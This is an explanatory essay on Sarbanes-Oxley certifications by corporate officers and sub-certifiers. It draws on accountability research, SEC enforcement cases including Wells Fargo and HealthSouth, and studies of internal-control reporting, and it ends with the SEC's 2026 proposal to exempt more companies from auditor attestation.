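Psychologists who study accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others, distinguish two kinds. People answer for how things turned out under outcome accountability, and for how they reached the decision under process accountability. For example, a plant controller might have to answer for whether the profit figure was right, or for whether they compared a sensible sample of invoices with the shipping records.

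In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments and concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under particular conditions. Before they make up their minds, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves to an audience. They must not know the audience's opinion, and the audience must be well informed, care about accuracy and be interested in how they reach their decision. People tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to look for arguments to defend a position they have already committed to.

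A typical cascade fails on at least two counts. The form arrives after the accounts have been drafted and managers have made the judgments behind them. With the filing deadline two weeks away, every signer can also guess which answer the chief executive would prefer.

The distinction also bears on the stubborn signers in Ang and Cheng's experiment, who had accepted responsibility for a decision and stuck to it. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) had students commit money to a product that then did badly. Students who expected to be judged on how they decided were less inclined to keep funding it than those who expected to answer for the result. People who answer for the result have a motive to keep hoping the project will recover, while those who answer for the method can drop it without losing face if their original reasoning was sound.

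Accountability for outcomes sometimes works better than accountability for process. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy outperformed those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge, and combining the two kinds of accountability brought some of the benefits of each.

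The tournament's questions had clear answers within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. An accounting error may surface years later or never, so most signers don't get this feedback. That favours holding managers to a method, at least for matters that nobody will soon test. But managers may learn to document the method instead of using it, because ticking a checklist is easier than comparing invoices with shipping records.

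Sarbanes-Oxley makes officers accountable for a result when they certify that the report is accurate, and for a process when they certify that they evaluated the controls. Because they certify accuracy only to the best of their knowledge, much of their accountability is for the process.

### How close the laboratory comes to a quarterly form

The honesty experiments are a poor match for most of what can go wrong in a cascade. Someone who inflates a puzzle score for a few dollars knows they are lying. The manufacturer's finance chief may sign a false statement believing it is true, in which case an appeal to conscience does little. Vance's experiment is closer to the problem of ritual sign-off because it measured how hard people worked to get the figure right.

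Laboratory experiments also leave out repetition. A division controller with ten years in the job has signed about forty forms, nearly all without reporting an exception, and may have stopped reading the wording. Even Shu and colleagues acknowledged that their supposed effect might fade once people got used to it. Real signers also have more at stake. Reporting an exception could delay the filing and embarrass a boss who decides on their bonus, while a false statement could get them fired.

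Experience might make real signers more alert than students. North Carolina State University describes an experiment by Joseph Brazel, Lorenzo Lucianetti and Tammie Schaefer with working finance chiefs, controllers and other corporate financial managers. The managers noticed red flags in the financial statements they reviewed. That is encouraging for signers who see the statements, but many sub-certifiers see only a questionnaire about their own area.

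A large company could test the effect of signing directly. It could draw lots to decide which plants use the standard form, which answer specific questions about their own controls, and which sign nothing for a year. Internal auditors would then check the same sample of invoices at each plant. They would need to keep the sample secret until the forms were in, so that nobody could prepare for it.

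## When false certifications are punished

Ang and Cheng's second experiment suggests that a certification works mainly through the consequences attached to it. If so, its value depends on how often signers are penalized for false ones. The SEC can bring only civil cases, so criminal charges under Section 906 are up to the Department of Justice. The SEC has usually sued over fraud and added the false certification as an extra charge.

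### How often the SEC uses the rule

*Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) examines more than two decades of enforcement under Rule 13a-14, the certification rule. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary of the article reports fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and finance chiefs under the rule from 2020 to 2024. The SEC filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2023 and 583 in 2024. Those totals include cases against brokers, investment advisers and others who certify no company reports, so the comparison overstates the neglect. Even so, fewer than five actions a year is very few for a rule that binds two officers at every reporting company.

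The SEC has never brought a case against an officer solely for certifying a report negligently, and it has apparently brought only one solely for knowingly certifying a false report. In nearly all the other cases, the certification charge accompanied a fraud charge. Most of the officers charged ran small companies, and two authors describe enforcement against the chiefs of S&P 500 companies as "nearly nonexistent". In *U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Enforcement Based on Deficient Disclosure*, Steinberg (2025) criticises the SEC more generally for declining to pursue directors and officers of large companies.

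Steinberg and Steinberg call this a deliberate policy choice. Part of the pattern could have more innocent explanations. Cases against small companies are easier to prove, because a chief executive with 40 employees probably saw the false invoices, while one with 40,000 can plausibly deny knowing about them. Small companies may also file more false reports. The counts do not show how much each of these matters.

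The figures stop in 2024, but some lawyers expect the risk to persist. *‘Back to Basics’ Enforcement May Not be Limited to Overt Misconduct* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hecht, a lawyer at Goodwin, thinks the SEC's interest in individual accountability keeps executives exposed, even for negligence, partly because they certify filings. Hecht advises companies on such risks, and his forecast includes no newer figures.

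### Signing without reading

In an early case, the SEC sued Cedric Kushner Promotions, a boxing promoter, and its executives in March 2004. Posner, in *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, quotes the complaint's allegation that Kushner, the chief executive, signed both the annual report and his certification without reading either. Earlier that day, the auditors had told him and other executives about material misstatements.

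Kushner relied on the word of a 27-year-old executive vice president whose job included checking filings with the auditors, according to *SEC Brings Another Certification Enforcement* (2004). The SEC argued that Kushner therefore knew the accounts were false or was reckless in not knowing. But the company had also allegedly filed forged auditors' reports, and the lawyer Ken Winer thought the SEC would probably have sued even if nobody had signed a certification. The case shows that an officer cannot safely ignore a warning and sign without reading, but it is weaker evidence about an officer who signs without reading when nobody has warned of anything.

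The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, came closer to that question in *SEC v. Jensen* in 2016. The SEC had accused officers of taking part in a scheme to report millions of dollars in revenue that their company never realised. The trial court ruled for the officers, but the Ninth Circuit threw out that judgment. According to FindLaw's *US Sec. & Exchange Comm'n v. Jensen* (2016), it held that the SEC can sue officers who certify false statements, as well as those who fail to certify at all. The court wrote that "a mere signature is not enough for compliance" (quoted in Simpson Thacher, 2016). Officers need a sufficient basis for believing that what they certify is accurate.

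The court's majority did not decide how blameworthy an officer must be. Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Whose “Misconduct” Triggers SOX 304 Disgorgement* explains that Judge Carlos Bea would have required at least recklessness. Steinberg and Steinberg argue that negligence is enough.

The difference matters most for honest but careless officers. Suppose the manufacturer's chief executive never asked whether anyone matched the December invoices while the clerk was away. If negligence is enough, the SEC need only show that a reasonable chief executive would have asked. Under Judge Bea's reading, it would have to show something closer to the chief executive ignoring an obvious danger. The SEC could test which standard applies by suing an officer only for negligent certification, which it has never done.

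### False statements about checking

An officer can also break the rule by lying about the process behind the accounts. The SEC (2014) charged Marc Sherman, the chief executive of QSGI, a Florida computer equipment company, and its former finance chief. The company's annual report stated that Sherman had taken part in management's assessment of internal control. The SEC alleged that he had not, and Dykema's *CEOs and CFOs Beware* adds that he allegedly did not know the framework the report named.

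Sherman and the finance chief, Edward Cummings, also certified that they had told the auditors about all significant deficiencies. According to the SEC, they had kept quiet about a Minnesota warehouse where staff often removed goods without recording it, and had hidden that the company was booking some stock and customer debts up to a week early so that it could borrow more. Cummings settled without admitting or denying the findings. He paid $23,000 and accepted a five-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company and a suspension of at least five years from accounting work for such companies. Sherman contested the charges.

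The paragraphs on controls make this kind of case possible. The SEC could show that the officers had lied about their checks without showing that QSGI's reported profit was wrong. But it also charged both men with fraud.

### Taking back pay

Officers can lose money even if they did nothing wrong. Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley applies when misconduct leads a company to break the reporting rules so seriously that it must restate its accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer must then repay any bonus, incentive pay or share awards they received in the 12 months after the company first published the false accounts, plus any profit from selling company shares in that period.

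In *Jensen*, the Ninth Circuit also held that misconduct by the company is enough, even if the two officers took no part. Suppose the manufacturer's sales staff had deliberately entered January sales in December, and the chief executive had received a $400,000 bonus after the company announced its $10 million profit. If the company had to restate the profit to $8 million, the SEC could demand the whole bonus, even though the chief executive knew nothing about the invoices.

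Section 304 gives an honest officer a stronger reason to check than a rule that punishes only knowing falsehood, because ignorance is no defence. It depends on the SEC taking action, though, and *The Unfulfilled Promise of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 304* (Fichtner, Rozycki and Heaston, 2015) called for far wider use. Since late 2023, stock exchange rules have also required listed companies to recover incentive pay from executives after a restatement, with no need to prove misconduct. Those rules take back only the part of the pay that the false figures had inflated, and they apply to executives whether or not they sign a certification.

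### Why a signature rarely proves intent

The best-known criminal case over certification ended in an acquittal. Richard Scrushy ran HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five former chief financial officers. One of them, Weston Smith, admitted to certifying false accounts. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him and were blaming him in return for lighter sentences. In June 2005, a jury acquitted him on every count.

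Scrushy had signed, but prosecutors still had to prove that he knew the accounts were false, which required testimony from people who had committed the fraud. In 2009, an Alabama judge hearing a shareholder suit found him responsible and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. A civil court requires less proof than a criminal one, so this ruling does not contradict the criminal verdict.

Investors who sue for fraud have a similar difficulty. Under a 1995 law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, they must set out facts that support a "strong inference" of intent or severe recklessness before their case can proceed. Many have cited the signed certification as evidence of this. Zito's 2007 review of the early decisions, *SOX 302 Certifications*, found that courts almost always rejected the argument when investors had little other evidence. In *Garfield v. NDC Health*, an appeals court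 reasoned that if a false certification were enough, every accounting error at a public company would count as evidence of fraud. A second appeals court agreed the following year.

The courts' reasoning makes sense as a matter of probability. Suppose one in ten chief executives of companies with false accounts knew the accounts were false. Guilty or innocent, they all have to sign, so the signature leaves the chance of guilt at 10%. Suppose also that auditors had specifically warned 60% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent. Among 1,000 such chief executives, 60 guilty and 45 innocent ones would have been warned, so the chance that a warned chief executive was guilty would be 60/105, or about 57%.

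These numbers are invented, but the court in *Garfield* drew much the same distinction. It held that a certification helps to prove intent only if the signer had reason to suspect a problem, because of glaring irregularities or other "red flags". In a case against Lattice Semiconductor, a court let investors who combined the certifications with other allegations proceed with their claims. A signature is therefore weak evidence of intent without evidence of what the signer had heard.

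### Wells Fargo

The fullest public record of a cascade going wrong comes from Wells Fargo, a large US bank. Its Community Bank division, which Carrie Tolstedt ran, served individuals and small businesses. The bank told investors that its strategy was to sell existing customers more of the products they needed, and it reported a "cross-sell metric", the average number of products per household, as evidence that the strategy was working. In 2014 the figure was about 6.17.

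Many of those products were accounts that customers had not asked for or did not need. Thousands of employees opened them under pressure from high sales targets, sometimes by forging signatures. The bank described the metric as counting products that customers used, but an unused debit card could remain in the count for up to four years.

#### Nine sub-certifications

In its complaint against Tolstedt, the SEC (2020) described a sub-certification process that was better than most. Each quarter, the controller's office in her division sent her the draft report with notes on the passages about the division and on anything that had changed. She read and asked questions about those passages closely. She then certified in writing to the chief executive and chief financial officer that, to her knowledge, the report contained no material misstatements. She also acknowledged that they were relying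 on her.

Tolstedt signed nine of these statements between August 2014 and August 2016. The SEC alleged that she knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the reports were misleading. Regional executives had told her repeatedly that the sales targets led to worthless sales. In June 2014, a resigning banker emailed her and others about "rampant practices to manipulate numbers". By November 2015, her own staff had found that more than half of the division's households held at least one inactive account.

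Tailored forms and careful reading therefore did not help. Warnings from the branches had gone up to a person whose reputation depended on the figure.

#### What the chief executive had heard

John Stumpf, the chief executive, certified five reports from August 2015, each time with a sub-certification from Tolstedt. He also had other sources of information about the misconduct. The *Los Angeles Times* had reported it in 2013, and he knew that the division dismissed roughly 1,000 employees a year for it. The SEC's *In the Matter of John G. Stumpf* (2020) lists what he learned around the time of the five reports.

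| Date of report | Reported products per household | What had happened beforehand |
|---|---:|---|
| 5 August 2015 | 6.13 | Los Angeles sued the bank; the chair of the board's risk committee complained twice about Tolstedt's presentations; the main regulator criticised the bank's oversight of sales |
| 4 November 2015 | 6.13 | Outside consultants told the board that sales goals conflicted with the bank's message about customers |
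| 24 February 2016 | 6.11 | Two directors urged Stumpf to replace Tolstedt; her team showed him that counting only active products would cut an earlier figure from 6.13 to 5.17 |
| 4 May 2016 | 6.09 | Tolstedt's team continued work on the new measure, without publishing it |
| 4 August 2016 | 6.28 for February, recalculated | The bank had announced Tolstedt's retirement; a narrower definition of "household" raised the figure |

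Stumpf did ask questions. In May 2015, he told Tolstedt's team that the committee would want to know how many employees the bank had dismissed and how many products it had opened without customers' knowledge. He missed the meeting at which she failed to provide the details, then put the chief risk officer in charge of the problem. His questions about idle accounts also helped prompt the analysis that produced the 5.17 figure.

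But he kept certifying reports that described the metric as a count of products in use. The SEC found that he had not made sure the assurances he received were credible, and that his reliance on Tolstedt and other senior officers was "unreasonable". By February 2016, comparing one slide with one sentence in the draft report would have revealed the discrepancy. Cooley PubCo concluded that officers should question sub-certifications when there are clear warning signs.

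#### The charges and what they cost

The SEC charged neither of them under the certification rule. It charged Stumpf under Sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act of 1933, which forbid misleading investors in the sale of securities and require proof only of negligence. He settled for $2.5 million in November 2020 without admitting or denying the findings. When the SEC (2020) announced the case, its enforcement director said the agency would hold responsible those who certify misleading statements despite warnings.

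The certification rule does not cover sub-certifiers, so Tolstedt could not have broken it directly. The SEC instead charged her with fraud and with helping the bank violate its reporting and record-keeping duties, and cited the sub-certifications as part of the evidence. In 2023 she too settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the SEC's *Former Wells Fargo Senior Executive Carrie Tolstedt Agrees to Settle* (2023), she agreed to a $3 million penalty, the repayment of about $1.9 million including interest, and a permanent ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

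Tolstedt was convicted of obstructing a bank examination, not of anything to do with the nine statements. In a May 2015 memorandum for the bank's regulator, she left out how many employees had been dismissed or had resigned while under investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Wells Fargo Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty to Obstructing Bank Examination*. She also agreed to pay the regulator $17 million and never to work in banking again. The plea agreement allowed prosecutors to seek up to 16 months in prison. The judge gave her three years' probation, including six months' home confinement, and a $100,000 fine, as Prentice and Stempel reported for Reuters. She was the only top executive to face criminal charges over the scandal, and the judge thought prosecutors had singled her out, according to the headline of American Banker's *No prison for Tolstedt in Wells Fargo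 scandal*.

Neither case used the certification rule, so a count of cases under that rule misses both. Officers who sign false statements therefore run a somewhat higher risk than Steinberg and Steinberg's numbers suggest. The two cases also support Steinberg and Steinberg's complaint, since the SEC chose a different law even against a chief executive who had certified five misleading reports after repeated warnings.

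The SEC had charged sub-certifiers before Tolstedt. In 2007, it charged senior executives of Tenet Healthcare, a hospital company, over an alleged scheme to meet earnings targets by exploiting a loophole in Medicare payments. They had all signed sub-certifications, and the charges included helping to violate the certification rule. Zito thought the signatures made no difference, because the executives were also responsible for preparing the company's financial reports and the SEC would have charged them with fraud anyway. He knew of no case that treated a false sub-certification as a violation of Section 302 in itself. Sub-certifications can still help investigators, because they record who vouched for which report and when.

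### When checking pays the signer

A simple calculation shows what these penalties can do. Suppose an officer cares only about money. Checking costs the officer *c* and lowers the chance of signing a false certification by *d*. A false certification leads to a penalty of size *F* with probability *q*. Checking then pays when

*c* < *d* × *q* × *F*.

Suppose proper checking takes $10,000 of the officer's time and lowers the chance of a false certification by two percentage points. The penalty is $2.5 million, the amount Stumpf paid the SEC. If every false certification led to that penalty, checking would save the officer 0.02 × $2.5 million, or $50,000, on average. Since checking costs $10,000, it saves the officer money only if the chance that a false certification is penalized exceeds 10,000/50,000, or 20%.

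The SEC brought fewer than 24 actions under the certification rule in five years, and these probably reached no more than a fifth of the companies with false certifications. A larger share would mean there were at most about 120 such companies, or 24 a year among the thousands that report, which seems too few. Cases under other laws raise the chance of punishment somewhat.

With the same cost and benefit of checking, a penalty below $500,000 cannot meet the condition even if the SEC catches everyone. Cummings paid $23,000 at QSGI. At Kiromic, a small biotechnology company, the former chief executive paid $125,000 and the former finance chief paid $20,000 over disclosure failures, Posner reports, and the company paid no penalty because it had reported itself and cooperated. For such officers, a ban from running public companies may matter more than the fine.

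The result changes when an officer has seen evidence that a figure is wrong. Suppose $10,000 of checking would then lower the chance of a false certification by 50 percentage points instead of two. With a $2.5 million penalty, checking is worth the cost if at least 0.8% of false certifications are penalized. Even rare enforcement could therefore make it worthwhile to follow up a specific warning, while doing little to encourage routine checks in a quarter when nothing seems wrong.

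The calculation also assumes that careless signers face the same risk as dishonest ones. If the SEC penalises only officers who knew a report was false or ignored red flags, an officer who has seen no sign of a problem has little to fear. An officer who checks and finds a problem must fix it or disclose it. A rule based on knowledge can therefore leave selfish officers better off not checking, unless the pay clawback or a real threat of negligence cases gives them a reason to check.

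### Reputation and the fear of prison

Officers can lose more than the official penalties. Stumpf lost his job and gave up unvested share awards worth about $41 million, and the board later took back another $28 million. The bank's main regulator fined him $17.5 million, according to Banking Exchange's *SEC Fines Ex-Wells Fargo CEO Stumpf $2.5m*. With the SEC penalty, these sums come to about $89 million. If an officer expected to lose that much, the $10,000 of checking that lowers the risk by two percentage points would pay if the chance of the loss exceeded about 0.6%. Officers may also lose their posts after a restatement without any official penalty.

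Fear of prison could have a similar effect, because even a remote chance of a ten-year sentence may worry people more than a fine. Some evidence suggests that executives were afraid. Zito wrote in 2007 that senior managers universally reviled the certifications and that a small industry of lawyers, accountants and consultants profited from their fears. The spread of sub-certification also suggests that executives were worried.

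But collecting signatures is easier than checking invoices, so a frightened officer may only collect signatures. An officer who knows how the criminal cases ended has less reason to be afraid, since Scrushy was acquitted and Tolstedt avoided prison. Stumpf lost more, but probably not because of his certifications. Wells Fargo's directors took back his pay after regulators fined the bank for opening accounts without customers' permission, and they would have had the same reason to do so if he had never signed a certification.

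## Whether certifications warn of weak controls

The SEC pursues so few false certifications that court cases show little about the rest, but restatements reveal more of them. Suppose the manufacturer's officers report in February that internal control was effective, and the following autumn the company discovers the false December invoices and restates its accounts. The restatement shows that a control had already failed when the officers signed, so a researcher can check the February report for a warning.

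Section 404 requires management to make that assessment, which is part of the annual report that the two officers certify. If management wrongly concludes that the controls are effective, both officers have certified a report containing that error.

### What restating companies had reported beforehand

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness while they were publishing the wrong figures. The others had reported that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share reporting a weakness fell during the study period.

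More recent figures look no better. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham, 2025), testimony to a congressional subcommittee, cites research by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession. From 2013 to 2022, 8% to 26% of management's control reports before a material restatement mentioned the problem that later caused it. Another 50% to 60% of companies mentioned it only afterwards. This test is stricter than Rice and Weber's because the report had to identify the relevant problem, not just any weakness.

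A company may fail to report a weakness because nobody found it or because somebody chose not to disclose it. Rice and Weber found signs of both. Companies were more likely to report a weakness if their auditors had put in more effort, which suggests that some weaknesses go unreported because nobody looked hard enough. They were also more likely to report one after a recent change of management or auditor, perhaps because newcomers have no past statements to defend. Companies were less likely to report if they needed to raise money from outside or paid their auditors more for non-audit services. A need for capital gives officers a reason to keep quiet about a weakness without making it harder to find.

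Hindsight probably makes the figures look worse than they should. Auditing standards treat a restatement as a sign of a material weakness, so a company that corrects its accounts will usually conclude that its controls were weak, though the weakness may not have been obvious earlier. At the manufacturer, a careful tester who sampled invoices from March and October would have found that the clerk had matched every one.

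### Weaknesses that never led to a restatement

Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to companies whose weak controls never led to a restatement. Results for those companies could be very different, because a company that reports a weakness may fix it before it causes harm.

Suppose 1,000 companies have a material weakness and 600 of them report it. Many of those 600 then repair their controls, so only 5% of them later restate their accounts, compared with 15% of the 400 that did not report the weakness. That makes 30 restatements by companies that had warned investors and 60 by companies that had not. In a study of those 90 restatements, only a third of the companies would have warned investors, even though 60% of all the companies with a weakness did.

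These rates are invented, and the bias could be in the other direction. If reporting a weakness leads auditors to search harder and find old errors, companies that report weaknesses will restate more often. A sample of restatements would then make officers look more candid than they are. Companies also don't always fix the weaknesses they report. Cunningham cites an early study of 733 companies that had reported weaknesses by the end of 2006. Only 59% had corrected the problem within a year, and 30% were still reporting the same weakness three years later.

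Researchers can avoid this difficulty by starting with the warnings and following the companies forward. CPA Practice Advisor (2017) describes a study of about 14,000 audit opinions on internal control at large and mid-sized companies. Some 1,500 opinions reported a material weakness, and in 127 of those cases, about 8.5%, a fraud came to light within three years. The researchers concluded that weak controls are associated with a higher risk of undiscovered fraud. Investors therefore have reason to take such a warning seriously, even though no fraud emerged in most cases. But these warnings came from auditors, and officers might not have given them unprompted.

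### How companies that warn are treated

Officers have less reason to report a weakness if they suffer for it. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Only 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 admitted at the time of the restatement that their controls had been weak. Of the 448 companies that acknowledged a weakness at some point, then, 30% had given a warning, close to the figure in the earlier study.

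Companies that had warned investors of weak controls generally fared worse after restating their financial results than companies that had not, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*.

| After the restatement | How much more likely if the company had warned |
|---|---:|
| SEC enforcement action | about 6% |
| Class action by investors | 5–10% |
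| New chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15–26% |
| Change of auditor | 6–9% |

After accounting for the size and length of the misstatement and the stock market's reaction, Rice, Weber and Wu found no evidence that companies were punished for failing to report a weakness, even in cases that showed signs of deliberate misreporting. Their explanation is that a company that has disclosed a weakness can hardly claim later that its managers didn't know about it. This fits how courts treat certifications, since a signature helps to prove intent only when the signer had some warning, and an officer who discloses a weakness creates evidence of that warning.

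The companies that gave a warning may also have had worse problems that the statistics did not capture. And the comparison covers only companies that restated, so it leaves out any restatements that the warnings helped to prevent. In the invented example, suppose officers lose their jobs in 40% of restatements that followed a warning and in 20% of the others. An officer who reports a weakness then has a 5% chance of a restatement and a 2% chance of losing the job over one. For an officer who keeps quiet, the chances are 15% and 3%. Reporting is still the safer choice, even though officers who reported are twice as likely to lose their jobs if a restatement happens.

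That calculation leaves out the cost of admitting a weakness. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), its proposal to exempt more companies from attestation, cites a 2009 study by Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues of companies that had reported deficiencies and later received a clean opinion on their controls from the auditor. The return that investors demanded for holding the shares fell by about 1.5 percentage points on average around the time of the clean opinion. This suggests that investors had demanded a higher return because of the weak controls until an outsider confirmed the repair, and that a chief executive's own assurance might not have been enough.

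#### Does compliance protect the chief executive?

Pozner, Mohliver and Moore (2023), in *The certification effect of new legislation*, studied whether companies replaced their chief executives after announcing a restatement. Smaller companies were exempt from Section 404 for several years, and the cutoff was largely arbitrary. After the Act, exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace the chief executive following a restatement, while companies that had to meet all of the Act's requirements became 26% less likely. If the replacement rate had been 20% before the Act, it would have changed to about 29% at exempt companies and 15% at the others.

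Pozner and colleagues argue that meeting strict rules makes a company look legitimate, which reduces the pressure on it when something goes wrong. The manufacturer's directors could tell angry investors that management had assessed the controls and an auditor had tested them, and keep the chief executive. Chief executives in both groups had to sign the Section 302 certification, so the signature alone cannot explain the difference. The protection seems to come from the larger compliance effort around the signature.

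Some of that protection may be deserved, because directors have better grounds for believing that an error was honest if an auditor has tested the controls. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Changed Firms’ Responses to Announcements of Earnings Restatements*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that companies in general became much more likely to replace their chief executives after a restatement than before the Act. The two results can both be true if exempt companies accounted for enough of the restatements, or if the samples differed. The Act may therefore have made chief executives as a group more accountable, while giving those at fully compliant companies some protection.

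### What changed when auditors began testing controls

For about two years, officers had to certify their companies' controls, but at most companies no auditor gave an opinion on them. Section 302 took effect in August 2002, and Section 404 applied to the larger companies only for financial years ending after mid-November 2004. Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, searched company filings from this period and found 261 companies that had disclosed at least one material weakness. Almost 7,000 companies filed reports on the SEC's domestic forms in 2004, so fewer than 4% had disclosed one.

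Auditors then began to report on controls. According to Cunningham, the number of opinions that found controls ineffective peaked at 480 by 2005, although smaller companies did not need an opinion. Officers seem to have been certifying many reports without disclosing weaknesses that an auditor would have found.

Auditors account for only part of the increase. Section 404 also required managers to formally assess controls themselves, so some of them were looking properly for the first time. Ge and McVay relied partly on a keyword search of annual reports, which may have missed some disclosures. On the other hand, some companies probably disclosed weaknesses in 2004 because they were preparing for their first control audit. The 261 therefore include some companies that might not have disclosed weaknesses if only a signature had been required.

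Many of the weaknesses were fairly obvious. Ge and McVay counted 493, and companies often blamed a shortage of qualified accounting staff. Others had poor rules for deciding when to record a sale, or let one person do jobs that should be split between two people. The manufacturer had that last problem when its sales staff entered their own invoices, and a chief executive could have found out by asking who was covering for the clerk.

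The companies that disclosed weaknesses tended to be smaller, less profitable and more complex. After allowing for those differences, Ge and McVay found that clients of large audit firms were more likely to disclose weaknesses, perhaps because those firms searched harder to protect themselves from lawsuits. Rice and Weber later found that, among companies that restated their accounts, clients of large audit firms were less likely to disclose them. They are particularly cautious about that result because auditors influence both which companies restate and which report a weakness.

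Evidence from banks hints that years of outside testing may strengthen controls. Since 1991, US law had required banks to have an independent accountant attest to management's statements about their controls. Banks and insurers made up 22% of the companies in Ge and McVay's comparison data but only 9% of those that disclosed a weakness. Government examiners also inspect banks, so the difference may not be due to the auditors.

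#### Who finds the problems

Auditors who test controls almost never publicly contradict the officers. At companies that need an attestation, managers and auditors report ineffective controls at nearly identical rates. The SEC points out that each side learns of the other's findings before they publish. If the manufacturer's auditor discovers the unmatched invoices in January, the chief executive will change the draft assessment, and investors will see two reports that agree.

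Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham used data from audit firms' own engagements to study control deficiencies before companies reported publicly. In *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (2011), they found that auditors had detected about three-quarters of the deficiencies that companies had not yet fixed, usually by testing controls. Managers also tended to rate deficiencies as less serious than the auditors did.

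The three-quarters figure leaves out problems that managers found and fixed before the auditors counted, so it overstates the auditors' share of all discoveries. The ratings matter because a company has to disclose a weakness publicly only if it is rated a material weakness. If the manufacturer's finance chief rated the missing check one step lower, as a significant deficiency, the audit committee would hear about it but investors would not. Without an auditor to challenge the rating, an officer could keep a weakness out of the annual report without denying that it existed.

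#### Companies without an attestation

In the SEC's figures for recent years, the smallest companies report ineffective controls far more often than larger ones. These companies are exempt from having an auditor give an opinion on their controls, so at first sight officers seem more candid when no auditor does so.

| Class of company | Auditor attestation | Reported ineffective controls, yearly average | Did so four years running, to 2024 |
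|---|---|---:|---:|
| Large accelerated filers | generally required | 5% | 0.4% |
| Accelerated filers | generally required | 16% | 4% |
| Non-accelerated filers | exempt | 42% | 25% |

Company size probably explains most of the gap, since a company with three accountants cannot easily separate their duties. Companies with an attestation also have a reason to fix a weakness before the end of the year, so the published assessment may never mention it. More troubling, the last column shows that a quarter of the exempt companies reported ineffective controls four years in a row. Their officers gave an honest warning, and the companies still did not fix the problem.

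Other exempt companies do not give the warning. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay, 2017) estimates that 9.3% of exempt companies misreported the state of their controls. It estimates that the exemption saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but that companies lost $719 million in later earnings because they left weak controls unrepaired. Investors were also slow to learn of problems that eventually reduced share values by $935 million. All these amounts depend on the researchers' method for identifying companies that had hidden a weakness, since the companies did not admit it.

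A newer study suggests otherwise. In 2020, the SEC exempted many companies with annual revenue below $100 million from the attestation requirement. Jennifer McCallen and colleagues (2024), whose working paper the SEC cites in its new proposal, compared these companies with others that still needed an attestation. Most of the exempt companies stopped buying one, but the researchers found no significant difference in how often management reported weaknesses or in the quality of the accounts.

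The two studies answer somewhat different questions, because many of the companies that Ge, Koester and McVay studied had never had a control audit, while those exempted in 2020 had recently been through one and could keep using the procedures they had built for it. Companies with little revenue also have fewer sales to record wrongly. A manufacturer with $900 million in sales and a dozen warehouses might do worse without an attestation, and the decline could take years to appear.

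An attestation can also miss a serious weakness, as it did at most of the restating companies in Rice and Weber's sample.

### The proposal to exempt most companies

The SEC's proposal of May 2026 would stop requiring an auditor's opinion at many companies but keep the officers' signatures. It would raise the size threshold to $2 billion and exempt every company for its first five years of public reporting. Of the 5,976 companies in the SEC's analysis, 1,596 would no longer need an opinion, and the share that needs one would fall from about 46% to 19%. The companies that would still need one account for 93.5% of the value of publicly held shares, according to the SEC's fact sheet *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026).

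Management at the exempt companies would still have to assess its own controls each year, and an auditor would still examine the accounts. In an ordinary audit, the auditor must understand the relevant controls and may test some of them. Auditors must tell management and the audit committee in writing about any material weakness they find. An officer who received such a letter and then certified the controls as effective would be ignoring a specific warning, which is the sort of conduct the SEC does pursue. But the auditor would not have to search for weaknesses as thoroughly, and investors would not see an auditor's opinion on the controls.

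#### The case for saving the cost

Companies do not publish what they pay for the attestation alone, so estimates rely on comparisons. The US Government Accountability Office studied 98 companies that had lost their exemption and found that their audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 in the year of the change, partly because of the attestation. A 2017 study put the increase at about $100,000. At $219,000 each, the 1,596 companies that would gain the exemption would save about $350 million a year. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that accounting firms stand to lose more than $400 million. The higher figure is plausible because these companies are larger than those in the earlier studies.

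Besides fees, companies pay for the staff time needed to document controls and answer the auditor's questions. The SEC expects its whole package of changes, which also cuts other disclosures, to save companies about $1.9 billion a year. It argues that cheaper compliance would encourage more companies to go public and stay listed. It also notes that fewer than 6% of exempt companies chose to have an attestation in 2024, which suggests that most thought it wasn't worth the price. But managers who suspect their controls are weak have another reason not to buy one, and the SEC acknowledges that companies may ignore the benefits to investors at large.

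The cost argument is strongest for very small companies, and most of those are already exempt. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, $219,000 is about 0.02% of sales. Existing rules also let most newly listed companies go up to five years without an attestation. The SEC accepts that the change may do little to attract new listings if founders think mainly about their first few years.

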